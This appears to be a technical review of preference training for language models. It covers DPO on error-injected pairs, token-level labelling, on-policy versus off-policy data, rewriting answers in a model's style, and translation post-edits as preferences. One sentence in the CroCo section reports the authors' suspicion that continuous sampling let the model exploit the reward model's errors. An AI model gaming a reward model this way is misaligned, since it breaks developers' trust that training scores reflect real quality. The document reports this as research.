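The arithmetic of DPO only partly supports this objection. Suppose a model working out 7 × 8 gives "56" a probability of 0.6, the common mistake "54" 0.3 and the rare mistake "65" 0.001, with the rest spread over other tokens. Whichever mistake an editor inserts, the pair pushes the logit for "56" up and the logit for the inserted number down by the same amount. If each moves by 0.5, the probability of "56" rises to 0.78 when the inserted error is "54" and to 0.71 when it is "65". The implausible error still gives about two thirds of the benefit, because most of the benefit comes from raising the logit for the right answer.

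Where the error is inserted matters more. A correction always falls where the model went wrong, but an editor inserting errors may pick a step the model already gets right 99% of the time. The model would learn little from either the correct number or the wrong one at that step.

### Solutions the model damages itself

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) describe a method called RISE, for error-injected self-editing, in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*. They had GPT-4o classify the mistakes that Qwen2-7B-Instruct made on MATH, a set of competition problems. About 75% of the mistakes were slips within a single step, such as a miscalculation, a wrong substitution or a missing term. They checked 50 of GPT-4o's labels by hand and found that 46 were right.

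In RISE, the model writes five step-by-step solutions to each of about 9,000 problems. When a problem has both right and wrong solutions, one of each forms an ordinary pair. The same model then edits every step of the right solution, following instructions to change a number or symbol, swap two terms or delete one. The instructions usually include a warning not to mention the error. Each edit changes around ten tokens, and a filter removes edits whose edit distance is too large.

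Each remaining edit gives a pair of single steps, one correct and one damaged, that follow the same problem and the same correct earlier steps. Because the pair ends with that step, few copied words can follow the error. DPO can change the probability of such words in the wrong direction. Xu and colleagues used one edited pair per problem for Qwen2 and three for Llama 3.1. They trained Qwen2-7B on only about 4,500 pairs, half of them edited.

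The loss adds DPO on the steps to DPO on the full solutions, plus a third term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RISE}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}^{\text{steps}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}^{\text{solutions}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{1}[G(y_w)<0]\,\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

The last term is SFT on the chosen text (for a step, $x$ includes the earlier steps). Like the penalty in DPO-Positive, it applies only once that text has lost probability, but it is much weaker. With $\beta=0.4$, DPO's gradient weight on the chosen text starts at 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and with $\lambda=0.05$ this term adds at most 0.05.

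The table shows accuracy on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

| Training | Qwen2-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2-7B, MATH | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 52.2 | 84.0 | 48.3 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 87.8 | 59.1 | | |
| Ordinary pairs only | 88.3 | 58.2 | 86.8 | 49.9 |
| Edited pairs only | 88.0 | 58.1 | 86.6 | 50.3 |
| Both, without the SFT term | 88.2 | 59.4 | 87.4 | 50.7 |
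| Both, with the SFT term (RISE) | 88.4 | 59.9 | 87.9 | 51.0 |

Qwen2-7B gained 3.0 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH. (Xu and colleagues report a gain of 7.9 on MATH, which doesn't match their own scores.) Models with about 70 billion parameters gained between 0.3 and 1.4 points on these tests.

Most of Qwen2-7B's gain didn't depend on the inserted errors. SFT alone on the chosen solutions, which the model had written itself, brought it to 59.1% on MATH. Adding edited pairs to ordinary ones raised the MATH score by 1.7 points, but it also doubled the number of pairs. Using more edited pairs per problem lowered Qwen2-7B's scores, so the larger dataset probably doesn't fully explain the 1.7-point gain.

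The rejected answers made a bigger difference outside mathematics. After SFT, Qwen2-7B's score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 43.9% to 31.1%, and its accuracy on individual cells of logic puzzles fell from 21.5% to 12.5%. RISE raised them to 47.5% and 23.2%. Such a large drop is surprising for SFT on a model's own text, and may be due more to how aggressively Xu and colleagues trained the model than to SFT in general.

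On MATH, RISE also reduced wrong substitutions and missing terms, the kinds of error it was meant to reduce, while ordinary DPO reduced neither. Models misunderstood problems more often after either kind of training, though the increase was slightly smaller with RISE.

RISE's benefit over ordinary DPO was smaller on a newer model. Qwen2.5-7B started at 74.36% on MATH and reached 75.00% with DPO and 75.06% with RISE. The model may have had fewer slips left to fix, or it may have needed harder problems.

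The size of the edit hardly mattered within the range Xu and colleagues tested. Raising the filter's distance limit from 0.01 to 0.2 changed the MATH score by at most 0.6 points. *SeaPO* (2025) compared four levels of inserted error and found that the first three generally helped, but the fourth, which made the rejected answers almost entirely wrong, brought negligible improvement.

### Wrong phrases in image descriptions

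*Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-Augmented Phrase-Level Alignment* (Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2025) presents HALVA, which inserts errors into image descriptions and is one of the methods in Yang and colleagues' comparison. Gemini Vision Pro, a Google model, wrote the correct answers, so the chosen side is off-policy here too. Sarkar and colleagues replaced true phrases in these answers with objects that often appear alongside the real ones in a large image dataset, or with suggestions from a language model. For example, "A young man in a white shirt" might become "A young woman in a black dress".

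The loss compares only the phrases that changed. If $p_c$ is the probability of a correct phrase and $p_h$ that of the wrong phrase in its place, the loss for that phrase is

$$-\log\frac{p_c}{p_c+p_h}$$

A separate term keeps the model's token probabilities close to the reference model's. Copied words after an error get no push from the comparison.

HALVA's loss also handles implausible errors better than DPO. The factor $p_h/(p_c+p_h)$ scales its gradient. If the correct word "man" has a probability of 0.6 and the wrong word "woman" has 0.2, the factor is 0.25. If the wrong word had a probability of only 0.001, the factor would be 0.0017. The corresponding factor in DPO starts at 0.5 for every pair, however unlikely the error, while HALVA's loss gives almost no weight to errors the model is unlikely to make.

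On AMBER, HALVA reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucinations much less than RLAIF-V or OPA-DPO did. But the share of real objects the model mentioned rose from 51% to 53% with HALVA, while it fell with OPA-DPO. HALVA did much better on yes-or-no questions about images, raising the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 74.7 to 83.4. Nearly all of that gain came from about 1,500 yes-or-no questions in the training data. Without them, the score was 74.1.

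Sarkar and colleagues also trained the same model on the same pairs with the DPO method from HA-DPO. After this training, 14.6% of the objects in the model's descriptions did not exist, compared with 11.7% for HALVA and 15.4% before training. Training on inserted errors therefore reduced nonexistent objects slightly when the loss covered the whole answer, and more when it targeted the changed phrases.

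### Training a model to spot the damaged words

*Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (Huang, Carvalho and colleagues, July 2026) introduced Token-Level Off-Policy Labeling (TOPL), which trains the model to label each word of a damaged text as good or bad, rather than to write either the correct answer or the damaged one. The model then uses the changed weights to write.

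The training data comes from *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024), which created synthetic texts with inserted errors to train FAVA, its model for finding and editing factual errors. If an edit changed "November" to "October", then "October" is a bad token and the unchanged words around it are good ones.

Huang, Carvalho and colleagues attach a small classifier to one of the network's intermediate layers. For each token, it estimates the probability $p_k$ that the token is good, given the source document and the text up to and including that token. With $z_k=1$ for a good token and 0 for a bad one, the loss is

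$$-\sum_k\big[z_k\log p_k+(1-z_k)\log(1-p_k)\big]$$

The original weights stay frozen. Training changes only the classifier and a set of small matrices added to the network's layers (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA). After training, Huang, Carvalho and colleagues discard the classifier, merge the added matrices into the network, and generate text with its original output layer. The training text is off-policy, but the model only takes it as input, and no step is designed to raise or lower the probability of writing any particular word.

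They tested the method on summaries of documents from 11 datasets not used in training. Another model scored how well each sentence of a summary agreed with the document. The table shows the average scores, multiplied by 100.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPL | 87.3 | 86.2 | 84.0 |
| SFT | 85.1 | 85.6 | 82.2 |
| DPO | 84.7 | 85.6 | 81.2 |
| Token-level DPO | 80.6 | 85.4 | 78.9 |
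| Unlikelihood training | 83.7 | 86.6 | 83.0 |
| TLDR | 85.3 | 85.1 | 83.3 |
| One label per summary | 84.3 | 81.4 | 81.6 |

TOPL did best on two of the three models. On Llama, it came second to unlikelihood training, an older method that directly lowers the probability of bad tokens. TLDR also trains a token classifier, but it adapts every layer, while TOPL leaves the last few unchanged because adapting them helped little or did harm. The last row shows a version of TOPL that only labels whole summaries as factual or not. It scored 2.4 to 4.8 points lower than TOPL on every model, so labeling individual words helps.

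The comparison with DPO is less convincing because DPO's learning rate was 100 to 200 times lower than TOPL's. The two losses aren't on the same scale, but DPO may have changed the model very little. TOPL's advantage also doesn't extend to all data. On held-out documents from FAVA itself, it scored 81.2 with Gemma, below SFT at 83.7 and DPO at 84.8.

Length can't explain all of TOPL's improvement in accuracy over SFT. TOPL's summaries were often shorter, which left fewer claims to get wrong, but with Gemma they were slightly longer and still more accurate.

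### Good tokens, bad tokens and random labels

Huang, Carvalho and colleagues then varied the labels for Qwen3-8B. Changing the share of bad tokens from about a third to two thirds made little difference. Removing all the bad tokens made the model much worse than one trained on a balanced set, even though the balanced set had slightly fewer tokens. This makes sense, because a classifier trained only on good tokens can reach a low loss by always answering "good", without using the document.

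When tokens were labelled good or bad at random, Llama and Gemma got much worse, but Qwen3-8B still wrote more accurate summaries than it had before training. Huang, Carvalho and colleagues point to earlier findings that Qwen models can improve even when the training signal is wrong. Some of Qwen's gain from TOPL may therefore not come from the inserted errors. Llama and Gemma give better evidence of the errors' effect. TOPL's lead over SFT is 0.6 points for Llama and 1.8 for Gemma, compared with 2.2 for Qwen.

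It is also not obvious why learning to spot errors should make a model write fewer of them. For a hidden state $h$, an adapted layer computes

$$h'=Wh+\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{r}v_i\,(c_i^{\top}h)$$

where $W$ holds the original weights, $r$ is 4 here, and training sets the vectors $c_i$ and $v_i$. Each $c_i$ measures how far the hidden state points in some direction, and the layer then adds $v_i$ in proportion. Huang, Carvalho and colleagues interpret the first as a detector of wrong words and the second as a push towards or away from factual writing.

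Their measurements partly support this. Given one good and one bad token, the detectors ranked them correctly about 75% of the time after TOPL and 63% after SFT, compared with 50% for guessing. Pushing the hidden states further in the "factual" direction improved the summaries up to a point, and pushing them the other way made the summaries worse. But the training loss only rewards telling the two kinds of token apart. It doesn't require the later layers to use that distinction to write better, and Huang, Carvalho and colleagues don't claim to have shown that better detectors cause the improvement.

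### Whether inserted errors need to be realistic

RISE offers some evidence that inserted errors don't need to match the model's real mistakes. Qwen2-7B scored 58.1% on MATH when it trained only on inserted errors and 58.2% when it trained only on pairs with its own real mistakes. Xu and colleagues also replaced their list of error types with a plain instruction to introduce an error, and the score was 59.7%, compared with 59.9% with the list. Making calculation errors dominate, as they do in the model's real mistakes, gave 59.0%. These comparisons are not very sensitive, though, because SFT on the correct solutions accounts for most of the gain. The model also inserted the errors itself, so they may have been closer to its own mistakes than another editor's would be.

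In *Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) directly compared realistic and artificial errors for models that describe videos. They banned the correct nouns and verbs, along with their synonyms, and had the model write captions using the most likely words that remained. These captions show what the model would say if it got the video wrong. Training against them worked better than training against false captions by GPT-4o. But adding the model's own errors to the rest of the method raised the average F1 score only from 37.0 to 37.9 for objects and from 29.9 to 30.0 for actions. The method aligns the model's internal representations of video and text instead of using DPO.

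The strongest evidence for the objection comes from Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They wanted small models to notice and fix their own mistakes in four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. They inserted errors into correct solutions and followed each error with an admission of the mistake and the right step. They then used SFT to train the models on everything except the errors.

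For multiplication, the inserted errors were realistic. Within 10,000 tries, the program for inserting errors reproduced, digit for digit, an error from at least 95 of 100 solutions in which a model had made a mistake. Yet Gemma 3 recognized 83% of inserted errors and only 20% of the errors that a model trained on clean solutions made by itself. Qwen2.5 recognized 78% of such errors but corrected only 40%, compared with 99% of inserted ones. When it failed, it often repeated the same wrong number. In Sudoku, its recognition rate fell from 94% for inserted errors to 8% for errors a model made by itself, although Wu, Kapur and colleagues didn't measure how realistic the inserted Sudoku errors were.

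The likely reason is that a program can insert a wrong sum into a step the model can do. The model can then redo the sum and see that the numbers differ, whereas redoing a sum it got wrong itself will probably give the same wrong number. An inserted error can fall in a step the model finds easy even if it exactly matches a real one.

RISE requires less of the model, which only has to make the right step more likely and doesn't have to notice a mistake. Its problem selection also helps with location, because a problem enters the training set only if the model solved it in some attempts and failed in others, so at least one of its steps is probably hard. When Xu and colleagues sampled more solutions per problem, the training set included more problems that the model almost always or almost never solves, and accuracy fell.

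A cleaner test would keep the correct steps fixed and vary only the rejected ones. Experimenters could sample the model several times at each step to see how often it makes an error, then train one copy on those errors and another on errors inserted at the same steps. A third copy could train on errors inserted at steps the model never gets wrong. This would separate the effect of using realistic errors from the effect of placing errors where the model makes them.

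## Whether pairs should come from the model itself

If both answers in a pair are sampled from the model being trained, every rejected answer contains a mistake the model really makes, at a step where it makes it, so nobody has to guess which errors are realistic. Two studies from 2024 are the usual evidence for training on such samples. Later work has found that the benefit depends on how good the model's own answers are.

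### What fresh samples add

Suppose developers want a model to write shorter answers. Its answers average 200 words and are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50, so about 2% of them are under 100 words. If training on pairs of these answers lowers the average to 150 and the standard deviation stays the same, 16% of new answers will be under 100 words. Sampling again after each round of training therefore gives the developers more short answers to use in the next round. If they kept using the original pairs, they would still be comparing answers of around 200 words, which the model now writes less often.

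In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) rewarded language models for short answers and varied how out of date the samples were when the model trained on them. Fresher samples led to shorter answers in fewer updates. When they instead rewarded answers close to the average length, freshness made little difference, because the model already wrote such answers. They conclude that on-policy sampling helps most when the best answers are unlikely under the reference model. Methods that make bad answers less likely, as DPO does, also generally beat methods that only imitate good ones, and this benefit added to the benefit of fresh samples.

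Fresh samples also show which answers gained the probability that others lost. In the doubling example, DPO with "7 14" preferred over "8 14" produced a model that usually wrote "7 16". Nothing in training directly lowers the probability of that answer if the dataset is fixed, because the dataset doesn't contain it. If the model keeps sampling during training, it will soon produce "7 16", and any competent judge will reject it.

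In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) investigated why sampling helps. They trained models with 770 million parameters using IPO, a relative of DPO that trains towards a fixed margin. The offline version used existing preference pairs. The online version sampled new pairs throughout training and labelled them with a preference model trained on the same existing pairs, so it drew on no additional judgments. Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Tang and colleagues tried several settings for the offline version and only one for the online version, so the comparison if anything favoured offline training.

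They then saved all the pairs from an online run and trained a new model on them in random order. On three of the four datasets, most of the gap remained, so the variety of the answers can't explain the advantage of online training. It seems to matter that the model trains on answers at about the time it would write them. The timing doesn't have to be exact, since light shuffling did no harm.

In another test, both answers in each pair came from the final online model, which was much better than the model being trained. The trained model improved only slightly. Sampling the pairs from a model close to the starting one helped more.

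This result may not apply to edits, even though they also introduce better text than the model writes. Tang and colleagues put strong answers on both sides of each pair, so whatever made both better than the model's own answers largely cancelled, whereas an edited pair has the improvement on only one side.

### When the model's own answers are too weak

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* reports a case where training a model on its own samples made it worse. Three models went through two rounds of DPO. Each round used pairs of either the current model's samples or other models' answers from UltraFeedback, and the same preference model labelled both kinds. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval scores.

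| Source of the pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| Others' answers | 27.73 | 20.77 | 5.97 |
| Own samples | 34.04 | 13.70 | 4.21 |
| Others' answers, then others' answers | 27.83 | 23.77 | 6.44 |
| Others' answers, then own samples | 40.57 | 33.28 | 4.92 |
| Own samples, then others' answers | 36.36 | 22.22 | 5.73 |
| Own samples, then own samples | 44.52 | 19.16 | 5.55 |

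Llama did best when trained on its own samples in both rounds. Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, lost 1.60 points when trained on its own samples and gained 0.16 when trained on others' answers. Zephyr did best when trained on others' answers first and its own samples second.

The proposed explanation divides training into two stages. In the preference injection stage, the model has learned little about which answers people prefer and rarely samples a good one, so it needs diverse examples from other sources. In the preference fine-tuning stage, it can already produce good answers, and the quality of the training data matters more than its diversity.

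Results from training Zephyr on a third dataset, made of pairs sampled from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, support this account. The Llama answers were better than the UltraFeedback answers but less diverse. In the first round, they raised Zephyr's score by 5.41 points, while the UltraFeedback pairs raised it by 12.65. In a second round, after one on UltraFeedback, the Llama pairs added 8.55 points, compared with 3.00 from further training on UltraFeedback and 12.51 from Zephyr's own samples. But without the correction for length, the Llama pairs and Zephyr's own samples gave nearly the same win rate (37.03% and 36.85%), so it is unclear whether the second stage requires the model's own samples or just good ones.

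Developers can use a simple test to find out which stage a model is in. The preference model compares the model's answers with others' answers to the same prompts, and if the others' answers win more often, the model should train on those. Llama's own answers won 62% of these comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. (The printed formula for this score reverses the two counts.) After training on others' answers, Zephyr's share rose to 66%, and its own samples became the better choice, as predicted. The test failed once, when Zephyr's share was 58% after a round on its own samples but others' answers still helped it more.

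The test only measures which source has better answers, so a developer could ignore the stages and train on the better source. But that rule would have been wrong for Zephyr's first round, when Llama's answers were better than UltraFeedback's yet helped less. UltraFeedback's answers may have helped more because they are more diverse, or because the two answers in each pair come from models of very different ability and so differ more in quality.

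The evidence from Phi-2 alone is weak. Its win rate without the length correction fell from 3.72% to 2.86%, a drop only slightly larger than the sampling error of about 0.7 points on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. But two other weak models followed the same pattern. Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 5.41% to 4.85% when trained on its own samples and rose to 7.24% when trained on others' answers. Pythia-6.9B got worse with either kind of data in the first round, but its own samples hurt it more.

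### How good the chosen answer is

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* proves that DPO does not raise the probability of a good answer that never appears in the data, which helps explain why weak models learn so little from their own outputs. The proof does not account for how training on one answer affects others, but these side effects are a poor substitute for training on the good answer.

The theory also predicts that the chosen answers matter more than the rejected ones. If two sets of rejected answers differ only in text that rarely appears among the chosen answers, they lead to much the same optimal policy.

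To test this, the experiments used five answers to each prompt, which a reward model ranked from best to worst. The model being trained was an SFT-only version of Llama-3.1-8B that scored 12.7 on length-controlled AlpacaEval. Each score below is the average of three runs.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | High | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 19.3 |
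| Best | Low | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 15.2 |

On UltraFeedback, replacing a low-ranked chosen answer with the best one added 10.7 points, while making the rejected answer worse added at most 2.9. But the chosen answer did not have to be good for training to help, since pairing a low-ranked answer with the worst one raised the score from 12.7 to 25.8, more than half of the largest gain.

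A further experiment mixed in rejected answers that the model had sampled itself. With good chosen answers, a 10% share of this on-policy data raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4. With poor chosen answers, the score rose only from 25.8 to 27.7. Increasing the share to 20% brought no further gain. The effect was surprisingly large for so small a share, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, fell by about two points. Edited pairs such as CLAIR's also combine good chosen answers with rejected answers from the model itself.

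Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, also found that the best source depends on the quality of the dataset's answers. They compared four training methods, including DPO, and trained 225 models with each. On Magpie-Air, whose answers came from a stronger model than those being trained, most methods did best with the dataset's answers. On UltraFeedback, whose answers were worse than what the models could already write, most methods did best with the model's own samples.

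The strength of the KL penalty also mattered, at least for the method that Matrenok and colleagues introduced. With $\beta=0.1$, the model's own samples worked better than the stronger model's answers. With $\beta=0.003$, which lets the policy move much further from the reference model, the stronger model's answers worked better and gave the highest scores overall. Learning unfamiliar text requires a larger change to the policy, which a strong penalty discourages. Learning a small edit requires less change than learning a whole answer from another model, so a strong penalty should interfere with it less, though nobody tested edits here.

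### Another model's answers in place of its own (CroCo)

*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) tested the value of on-policy data directly, by keeping the training recipe the same and changing only the model that wrote the answers. It trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model. In the on-policy version, EuroLLM answered each of 20,000 prompts 64 times in each of seven languages, and a reward model scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and the answer scoring closest to two standard deviations below the average for that prompt became the rejected one. In the off-policy version, a smaller model, aya-3B, wrote all the answers.

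DPO with EuroLLM's own answers improved the model's benchmark average in 10 of 14 cases (seven languages, trained separately and together). Using aya's answers instead mostly helped less. In separate training, Italian gained the most from EuroLLM's own answers, 3.6 points, but lost 0.5 points with aya's. When EuroLLM trained on all seven languages together, the average gain was 0.43 points with its own answers and 0.20 with aya's, although Danish improved more with aya's.

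Zhang, Basirat and Elliott conclude that it matters whether the data is on-policy, not how good it is. Their experiment can't separate the two, because aya-3B scores lower than EuroLLM in all seven languages and probably writes worse answers. Training aya on EuroLLM's answers would have been more informative, since they would have been off-policy but probably better than aya's own.

The source of the answers mattered much more for SFT than for DPO. Fine-tuning EuroLLM on its own highest-scoring answers in all seven languages left its average score unchanged, while fine-tuning it on aya's highest-scoring answers lowered the average by 6.8 points. This makes sense if aya's habits mostly cancel out under DPO, whereas SFT trains EuroLLM to copy them. But the learning rate for SFT was also 40 times higher, so SFT could do more damage.

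Continuous sampling didn't help on Danish tasks. Pairs sampled once before training improved the score by about 0.6 points, while sampling throughout training changed it by at most 0.2 points. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott suspect that the model was learning to exploit the reward model's errors. They tested only one language and drew 16 samples per prompt instead of 64, so this is weak evidence against the 2024 results.

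### Answers beyond the model's best sample

Choosing the best of several samples can't produce a better answer than the model wrote. Suppose a description has three errors in separate places, and at each place the model would write the right word one time in five. If the three word choices are independent, only 0.8% of samples get all of them right. The chance of getting at least one such sample is 4% with five samples and 40% with 64. An editor can fix all three errors at once, using words the model would have written fairly often in those places.

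An edited output can therefore be much better than the model's best sample without containing any word the model was very unlikely to write. When the model would almost never have written the right word, the edit has greater drawbacks but also greater benefits.

Earlier comparisons don't settle which effect is larger, because the corrections compared with RLAIF-V's samples fixed other models' mistakes, the winner a judge picked in CLAIR was only the better of two samples, and the responses within DCRM's single-source pairs were also more alike. A more demanding test would compare edits with the best of 64 samples, using the same model and prompts.

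### Rewriting answers to suit the model

If unfamiliar wording is the main cost of using better answers, developers can try to remove it by rewriting the answers in the model's own style. Researchers have mostly studied this for SFT. It requires a measure of how well a text fits the model, and the text's probability alone is a poor one, because every continuation has a low probability where many words are possible. In *Towards On-Policy SFT*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) correct for this by adding the model's entropy at each position:

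$$\varphi_t=\log p_t(y_t)+H[p_t],\qquad H[p_t]=-\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Here $p_t$ is the model's distribution over the next token. The entropy $H$ is high when the model is uncertain, so an improbable word is penalized less there. $\varphi_t$ averages zero over the model's own samples. In the restaurant sentence, if the remaining probability of 0.1 belongs to a single token, "2" scores 0.39, "3" scores −0.31 and the third token scores −1.40.

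Zhang, Liu and colleagues also state that text from any other source averages zero or less, but a writer who always chose the model's most probable word would score above zero. The measure still worked well on the datasets they tried. Most words in another writer's text had ordinary scores, and a few very low scores accounted for the mismatch. A light edit should therefore add only a few very low-scoring words.

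They then gave a model a question with its correct solution and asked it to write the solution in its own style. The results looked like the model's own writing but did not fit its distribution by this measure. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*. When the prompt contains the solution, the model readily writes steps it would rarely produce from the question alone, which is all it will have after training. Similarly, when a model revises its own answers using feedback, as Llama did for CH-Wang and colleagues, the revised text may be unlikely without that feedback in the prompt.

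Zhang, Liu and colleagues try to solve this with hinted decoding, which combines two sets of predictions from the same model. One, $p_I$, comes from the model when it sees the solution, and the other, $p_m$, when it sees only the question. The program chooses each token using

$$\log p=(1-\lambda)\log p_I+\lambda\log p_m$$

rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The weight $\lambda$ rises with the entropy of $p_I$. Where the solution dictates the next token, such as a number, the model that sees it decides. Where several phrasings would do, the model that sees only the question has more influence. Once the reasoning is finished, that model writes the final answer alone, so faulty reasoning tends to produce a wrong answer that a filter can catch.

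The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on math problems. The model attempted every problem once, and the rewriting methods were applied only to the ones it got wrong. The table shows average accuracy on three competition benchmarks and three broader ones.

| Training | Competition math | General math |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.48 | 52.32 |
| SFT on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 | 30.07 | 48.33 |
| SFT on the model's own correct attempts | 33.88 | 52.79 |
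| Own correct attempts and prompted rewrites | 35.09 | 52.39 |
| Own correct attempts and hinted decoding | 36.63 | 53.42 |
| DPO, 16 attempts per problem | 34.49 | 52.41 |

Training Qwen on the stronger model's solutions made it worse, and training it on its own correct attempts barely helped. The largest gains came from solutions to problems Qwen had failed, written mostly in its own style. This supports the idea behind editing, that a model can learn from answers it wouldn't have found itself, as long as they stay close to how it writes. Many edits also leave text after the correction that still follows from the original mistake. Hinted decoding avoids this because the model writes each word after seeing any earlier corrections.

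Zhang, Liu and colleagues also propose giving less weight to words that fit the model badly, which could be a mistake for edited answers. In one test, they left out all tokens with $\varphi_t$ below a cutoff. With Qwen2.5-7B, a cutoff of −5 gave an average accuracy of 59.1%, compared with 55.7% for −1 and 52.5% for −10. Apparently, it helped to train on moderately surprising words but not on extremely surprising ones. The correction from "2" to "3" in the restaurant sentence would survive the −5 cutoff. But if a model splits nearly all its probability evenly between two wrong words and gives the right one 0.001, the right word scores about −6.2, and the cutoff would remove the one word the editor had added.

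Wang and colleagues instead trained the rewriter with reinforcement learning. A rewrite gets a reward only if its final answer is correct and a judge accepts its reasoning. The reward is higher if the original model assigns the rewrite high probability given only the question, and if the rewrite differs from other valid ones. When a rewrite fails the check, the original solution stays in the dataset. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct after training on math problems.

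| Training | Math | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.90 | 45.21 |
| SFT on the original solutions | 21.81 | 37.26 |
| SFT on prompted rewrites | 19.84 | 40.32 |
| SFT on rewrites by the trained rewriter | 21.12 | 43.17 |
| Reinforcement learning on math directly | 19.83 | 43.18 |

The trained rewriter kept most of the gain in math and avoided about three quarters of the damage to general ability. Without the reward for a rewrite's probability given the question alone, the general score fell to 39.37, lower than with prompted rewrites. Familiar wording therefore seems to protect what the model already knows. The trained rewriter's advantage over prompted rewrites may also come partly from having more of its rewrites pass the check (75% versus 66%), which left fewer original solutions in the data.

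Maximizing probability risks making the text more predictable than what a model normally writes. The reward for variety counteracts this, and removing it lowered the math score to 20.18. Training the rewriter took about 38 GPU-hours, compared with 6 for the fine-tuning, though developers can reuse the rewriter on other data for the same model.

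## Edits by translators and by users of writing assistants

RLHF-V's annotators were paid to correct image descriptions for use as training data, whereas translators and office workers correct machine-written text because they have to publish or send it. These corrections are a by-product of their work, so a developer can get far more of them. But translators and office workers stop editing when the text is good enough for their own purposes, and the text often comes from a different model than the one a developer later wants to train.

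### Post-edits as preferences

In much commercial translation, a translator corrects a machine-written draft, a process called post-editing. Companies usually publish the corrected text, or post-edit, and discard the draft. If they train on the post-edit at all, they use it as an SFT target. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) proposed keeping the draft and using the two texts as a preference pair.

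They argue that such pairs may be more reliable than rankings. An annotator who ranks two finished translations may find one more fluent and the other more faithful, with no obvious way to weigh fluency against faithfulness. An earlier translation study found that people agreed less when ranking pairs than when rating single translations on a five-point scale. A post-editor doesn't face this choice, because they revise the draft into something they consider better.

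The argument is plausible, but Berger and colleagues didn't measure how often post-editors agree. A post-edit records one translator's opinion, and another might have left the draft alone or changed something else.

The experiments trained Tower-Base, an open multilingual language model, on English–German and English–Russian post-edits from public competitions. Other translation systems had written the drafts, so both the draft and the edited version in each pair were off-policy. Translators had changed nearly all of the 7,000 German drafts but left 57% of the 9,290 Russian drafts unchanged. The unchanged drafts form pairs of identical texts, which contain no preference but can still be used for SFT.

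The preference loss was IPO, whose fixed target for the margin $\Delta$ is $1/(2\beta)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\left(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Berger and colleagues also tried adding an SFT term to this loss. The table shows scores from XCOMET-XXL, a neural network that rates translations, used here without reference translations for comparison.

| Translations | English–German | English–Russian |
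|---|---|---|
| Original drafts | 94.47 | 91.35 |
| Post-edits | 97.01 | 93.78 |
| Tower-Base, untrained | 94.75 | 65.07 |
| SFT | 97.01 | 93.55 |
| IPO | 97.18 | 72.90 |
| IPO with an SFT term | 97.51 | 93.73 |
| SFT, then IPO | 97.48 | 94.40 |
| SFT, then IPO with an SFT term | 97.57 | 94.76 |

SFT followed by preference training beat either one alone in both languages, as it did for image descriptions with OPA-DPO. The order mattered most for Russian. Untrained Tower-Base often translated the instructions into Russian and ignored the source text, and IPO alone did little to fix this. For German, where the model could already translate, adding an SFT term to IPO worked almost as well as running SFT first. The two-stage methods also scored better than SFT alone on MetricX, another automatic metric, but no people rated the translations.

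SFT on the post-edits also made the uncorrected drafts more likely, although the model had never trained on them, because a draft and its correction share most of their words. In Russian, the drafts gained more than the post-edits did. Preference training widened the gap between post-edits and drafts. Tower-Base gave the post-edit a higher average probability per token in 57.8% of German test pairs before this training, 61.7% after SFT, and 69.9% after SFT and IPO.

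IPO sets the same target margin for every pair, a drawback for edited pairs that Berger and colleagues raise as a question for future work. If two translations share a long opening, the words after it have to produce the whole margin, whereas two unrelated translations can spread it over every word. Smaller edits therefore require a larger change per word.

In 2023, Berger and colleagues tried a method that works on individual words. The model being trained translates every sentence again in each pass over the data, and a program compares the result with the existing post-edit. Tokens that appear only in the model's translation get a negative weight in the loss, so training makes them less likely. The penalized words are ones the model currently writes, which may not be true of words that translators removed from another system's drafts. But no translator has seen the new translation, so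 some of the penalized words may be good alternatives to those in the post-edit.

### Choosing between valid terms

Post-edits can also correct a word that would have been right in another context. The business-software company SAP has a dictionary with 27 German translations of "transfer", and the right one depends on whether the text is about goods, data or a phone call. In *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits*, Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues (2025) collected 123,518 examples in which a post-editor had replaced one valid dictionary term with another.

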